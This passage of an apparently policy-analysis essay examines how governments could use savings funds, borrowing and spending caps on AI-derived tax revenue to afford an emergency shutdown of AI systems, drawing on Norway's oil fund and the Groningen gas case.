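Even this is generous, because only the reserve of 129.2 trillion won would be available in an emergency. It would last about 11 months, or seven if it first lost 35 percent of its value. If the government also lost its entire chip windfall, *s* would be 19 percent instead of 10, and the reserve would last about seven months even at full value.

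California's rainy day fund, filled to its legal limit, could also cover the gap for about seven months, if the state were allowed to use all of it at once.

The Norwegian Ministry of Finance expected the oil fund to be worth NOK 20,500 billion at the start of 2026, more than nine times that year's government spending. By simple division, that would cover a gap of 17.5 percent of spending for 53 years. But the budget already relies on the fund for more than a quarter of spending, so a withdrawal of AI would add a second claim. If the fund lost 35 percent of its value, earned nothing afterward and had to cover both claims, it would run out in just under 14 years. Norway would still have ample time to adjust, and its gap would probably be smaller because it collects little tax from AI companies.

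### Borrowing instead

A government with good credit might not need a fund for a short withdrawal. If a government spends 40 percent of GDP, a gap of 17.5 percent of its budget is 7 percent of GDP. The United States ran a federal deficit of about 15 percent of GDP in 2020 and had no trouble finding lenders. A government that borrowed the full three years' shortfall at a real interest rate of 3 percent would pay about 1.6 percent of its yearly budget in interest, which is a tolerable amount to pay to avoid a catastrophe.

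Borrowing would be harder if lenders doubted that the revenue would ever return. In the pandemic they could expect the economy to reopen, whereas a permanent withdrawal would leave the state with the same gap every year and a growing debt. Lenders would want to see how the state planned to raise taxes or cut spending.

Some governments are also counting on AI to make their existing debts affordable. *Even an AI-Sparked Economic Miracle Will Not Save the Federal Budget* (Riedl, 2026) describes the technology industry's pitch to Washington that AI will greatly increase tax revenue and shrink deficits. Riedl does not believe it, but a preliminary analysis by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a university forecasting group, found that AI could reduce American deficits by $400 billion by 2035. Any lender who had counted on that growth would ask for a higher interest rate once a withdrawal of AI ruled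 it out. The same lender might worry about debt the state had taken on to build AI infrastructure. *Before AI gains materialize* (Bove, 2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's calls the fiscal risk from such projects "indirect but potentially material".

Banks, insurers and pension funds, the usual buyers of government bonds, would have less to lend if they lost money on bonds issued by AI data center companies. Information Matters' *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (2026) notes that the biggest of these companies issued more bonds in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, and that the Bank of England now treats advanced AI as a risk to financial stability. But frightened investors often sell shares and buy government bonds.

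Governments that already owe a lot would have the least room to borrow. In October 2026 the OBR forecast that British debt would stabilize at a high level, and that the government would meet its main fiscal rule by a margin small compared with the risks (Hall-Strutt 2026, *Rising energy prices and interest rates drive higher government borrowing*). Britain would very likely still be able to borrow, but it might have to promise unpopular tax increases in the same week it switched off the country's AI systems.

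For these reasons, even a fund that covered six months would be useful. The government could keep paying pensions and salaries while markets settled and parliament agreed on a plan, without having to sell bonds when borrowing was especially expensive.

### How long it would take to save

When a government saves some of its AI revenue, its fund grows and its ordinary spending depends less on AI. Suppose the state collects 100 a year, of which 10 comes from AI. If it spends everything, a withdrawal leaves it short by 17.5. If it has been saving half of its AI revenue, its services cost only 95, so the shortfall is 12.5 and the fund can be smaller. The table ignores interest.

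| Share of AI revenue saved | Yearly deposit | Yearly gap after a withdrawal | Fund for three years | Time needed to save it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 17.5 | 52.5 | Never |
| A quarter | 2.5 | 15 | 45 | 18 years |
| Half | 5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 7.5 years |
| All | 10 | 7.5 | 22.5 | 2.3 years |

Saving four times as much therefore cuts the wait to one-eighth. Saving all the revenue is much easier when it first arrives than after the government has used it to hire people. A state that spends the full 100 would have to cut services or raise other taxes by 10 to start saving later.

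A fund that could permanently cover the remaining gap of 7.5 would take much longer to build. If the state saved all its AI revenue and earned 3 percent a year, it would need about 19 years. If it saved half, it would need about 42.

There may not be that much time. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in November 2026 that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. They define this as a system that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They consider it urgent to pause or slow development because they believe companies are not on track to make such systems safe.

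If a government began saving half its AI revenue in January 2027, by the end of the year it would have enough to cover its gap for about five months. If it saved all that revenue, it would have enough for about 16 months. The savings would help, but a government that had to act in 2027 would depend mainly on borrowing.

The forecast could easily be wrong. It relies most on an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to. Less than three months earlier, even the forecasters' most aggressive model had implied less than a 4 percent chance that AI would speed up progress as much as they now think it has. One of their simpler methods points to mid-2028. A government also could not tell when to withdraw AI from the arrival of a superhuman researcher alone, because a dangerous failure could happen sooner, or not for many years.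 A government that starts saving now is preparing for the possibility that it has more time than Lifland and colleagues expect.

### Would ministers use it?

A fund changes the decision only if money is part of what holds ministers back, as it was at Groningen. If the Dutch government had saved several years' gas revenue, the finance minister would have had a weaker argument against cutting production, and the economics minister might have got the lower limit he had proposed.

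A fund would also make it harder to frighten ministers with warnings of fiscal ruin. If an AI company warned that the state could not pay pensions without it, the finance ministry could publish the fund's size and how many months it would last. With no fund, ministers might have to take the warning seriously without time to check it.

A withdrawal could be worth its cost even for a state with no savings. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* points out that American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. For a state that spends 40 percent of GDP, the three-year shortfall in the main example is about a fifth of a year's GDP. Lost output would add to the cost, and the comparison holds only if the withdrawal removed the danger. But the calculation suggests that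 the timing of the cost is a bigger obstacle than its size. The bills would arrive immediately, while the benefit would be a disaster avoided, which nobody would see. A fund would help by paying the early bills.

However, ministers with a fund may let the state rely more on AI. Suppose a government has saved enough to cover three years and then allows AI revenue to grow from 10 to 20 percent of its budget. The yearly gap rises from 17.5 to 27 percent, and the same fund lasts less than two years. Norway's budget has come to rely more on the oil fund as the fund has grown, and a government with an AI fund could likewise come to rely more on AI revenue. Companies and hospitals might also spend less on backup systems if they expected the state to compensate them.

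Many objections to a withdrawal have nothing to do with the budget. On December 6, 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the British business secretary, argued against laws to slow AI development. He said that Britain would lose access to the best models, that its economy would suffer, and that no single country could restrain the race between the United States and China (Mills 2026, *UK AI Regulation Risks Cutting Britain Off Frontier Models*). A fund would not address any of these objections. Reynolds was talking about slowing development, not about an emergency, and he might judge a visible danger differently. But in an emergency, AI companies, their staff, their shareholders and people who used AI every day would make similar arguments.

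Governments also sometimes restrict AI without having saved anything. The University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) observes that the American government has shown it can have AI models withdrawn. The United States runs a large deficit and has no AI fund, yet it ordered Fable 5 offline and held back OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models for twelve days. These orders are weak evidence about a general withdrawal, because each affected one company's newest models while the rest of the industry kept running, which put almost no government revenue at risk.

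### Norway keeps producing oil

Norway is a useful test because its government could afford to give up oil revenue. Without the NOK 521 billion of net petroleum income expected in 2026, Norway could spend about NOK 16 billion less each year under its 3 percent guideline, or 0.7 percent of the budget. After ten years without oil income, the reduction would be about 7 percent of the budget. The government would also collect less tax from oil companies' suppliers and workers, but few other oil exporters could stop so comfortably.

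Norway has not chosen to end its oil industry. In late 2025 the Green Party, one of four small parties whose votes the Labour government needed to pass its budget, demanded a gradual phase-out of the industry by 2040. Labour refused, although losing the budget vote would have forced Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre to call a vote of confidence. Støre told parliament that his government "wants to develop, not dismantle" the industry (Solsvik and Fouche 2025, *Norway government secures budget backing, preventing cabinet fall*). The deal the parties reached on December 3 did not include the phase-out, but the Greens got a commission on how the economy can adapt as production declines.

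This is good evidence that savings are not enough to make a government give up a profitable industry. Oil and gas is Norway's largest industry, and many people's jobs depend on it. Norway is also Europe's main gas supplier, and European governments have wanted its gas even more since they lost most of their Russian supply. Doubling the fund would not remove any of these reasons to keep producing.

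Norway's continued oil production is much weaker evidence that savings make no difference. Most Norwegian politicians do not want to end production, so they have never needed the fund to make ending it affordable. The harm from Norwegian oil also builds up slowly and falls on the whole world, and other producers might replace some of the lost supply. At Groningen, by contrast, gas extraction caused earthquakes that damaged Dutch voters' houses, and stopping production would stop the damage. The Dutch government had a strong reason to act, and the budget was one of the things that delayed it.

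An emergency withdrawal of AI could resemble either case. If a dangerous system were running in a country's own hospitals and power grid, and switching it off would end the danger, the government would be in a position like the Dutch government's, and a fund might bring the decision forward by weeks or months. If the danger came mainly from AI systems abroad, ministers could argue, as Reynolds does about slowing AI, that acting alone would be costly and achieve little. A larger fund would not change that argument. A buffer is therefore most useful to governments that can remove most of the danger themselves, or that have already agreed to act with others.

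### Rules written for a shutdown

A government could design the rules for its savings to make it easier to withdraw AI. No government has tried such rules, so the case for them rests on the arithmetic and on what went wrong with other funds.

The most useful rule would limit how much AI-derived revenue the state may spend on regular services. With a cap of 5 percent of the budget, a state that collected 10 percent of its budget from AI would have to save half of that revenue, as in the table. The cap would also stop ministers from treating the fund as permission to rely more on AI, since any further growth in AI revenue would go into savings. The government should apply the cap from the first year of the windfall, before anyone relies on the money. South Korea made a large deposit at the start of its boom, but let part of it pay for programs that will be hard to end.

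Officials would need a definition of AI-derived revenue that ministers could not easily change. Taxes on AI profits are collected with other corporate taxes, and taxes on AI workers' shares are recorded as ordinary income tax. An independent fiscal council could keep a list of AI companies and count the corporate and payroll taxes they pay. This count would miss taxes from companies that only use AI and from shareholders who sell AI stock, so the cap would have to be stricter to allow for the missing revenue.

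A cap would become very hard to keep if automation eroded taxes on labor. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing the use of AI models, also describes this danger. Suppose AI revenue grew to 30 percent of the total because wage taxes had shrunk. A 5 percent cap would then force the state to save a quarter of everything it collected while unemployed people needed more help. The cap suits a period when AI revenue comes on top of ordinary taxes, but once AI revenue has replaced them, the state would have to find other taxes that would still raise money if AI were shut down.

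The law should also name an AI shutdown in its escape clause and say what happens next. Requiring the finance minister's approval to release money would let the minister most worried about the budget delay the safety decision. The order to withdraw AI could instead open the fund automatically. To stop a government from ordering a token suspension to get at the savings, the law could limit payments to the lost revenue and extra costs that the fiscal council has verified, with a small advance for the first weeks.

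The clause could include the five-year schedule for adjusting to a permanent loss. If AI came back, the government would cancel the remaining steps. Lenders would know in advance how the state planned to balance its budget, which might make them more willing to lend what the fund could not cover. Ramzanali similarly argues for debating crash legislation early, because in a crisis lawmakers rush and drop reforms that take time to prepare.

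The government might do more good by spending part of the money on making a withdrawal less disruptive. If backup systems and trained staff reduced *k* from 5 to 2.5 percent and *e* from 3 to 1.5 percent, the yearly gap would fall from 17.5 to about 13.8 percent. A fund meant to last three years could then be smaller by about 11 percent of one year's budget, so preparations that cost less than that would save money overall if the withdrawal happened.

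Bellon and colleagues make a related case for investing in British AI. They estimate that a domestic alternative almost as good as the best foreign models would recover about £40 billion a year of the £82 billion lost to a 25 percent markup, while the government has committed just over £2 billion to AI investment. But a British model would help only if foreign suppliers cut Britain off. If the government had to switch off all advanced AI, it would have to switch off the British model too. Preparing for that would mean turning to older software and people, which is why *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* asks whether an organization could still stop relying on AI in practice. A hospital could find out by rehearsing a week without AI every year, which would also show the finance ministry the actual value of *e*.
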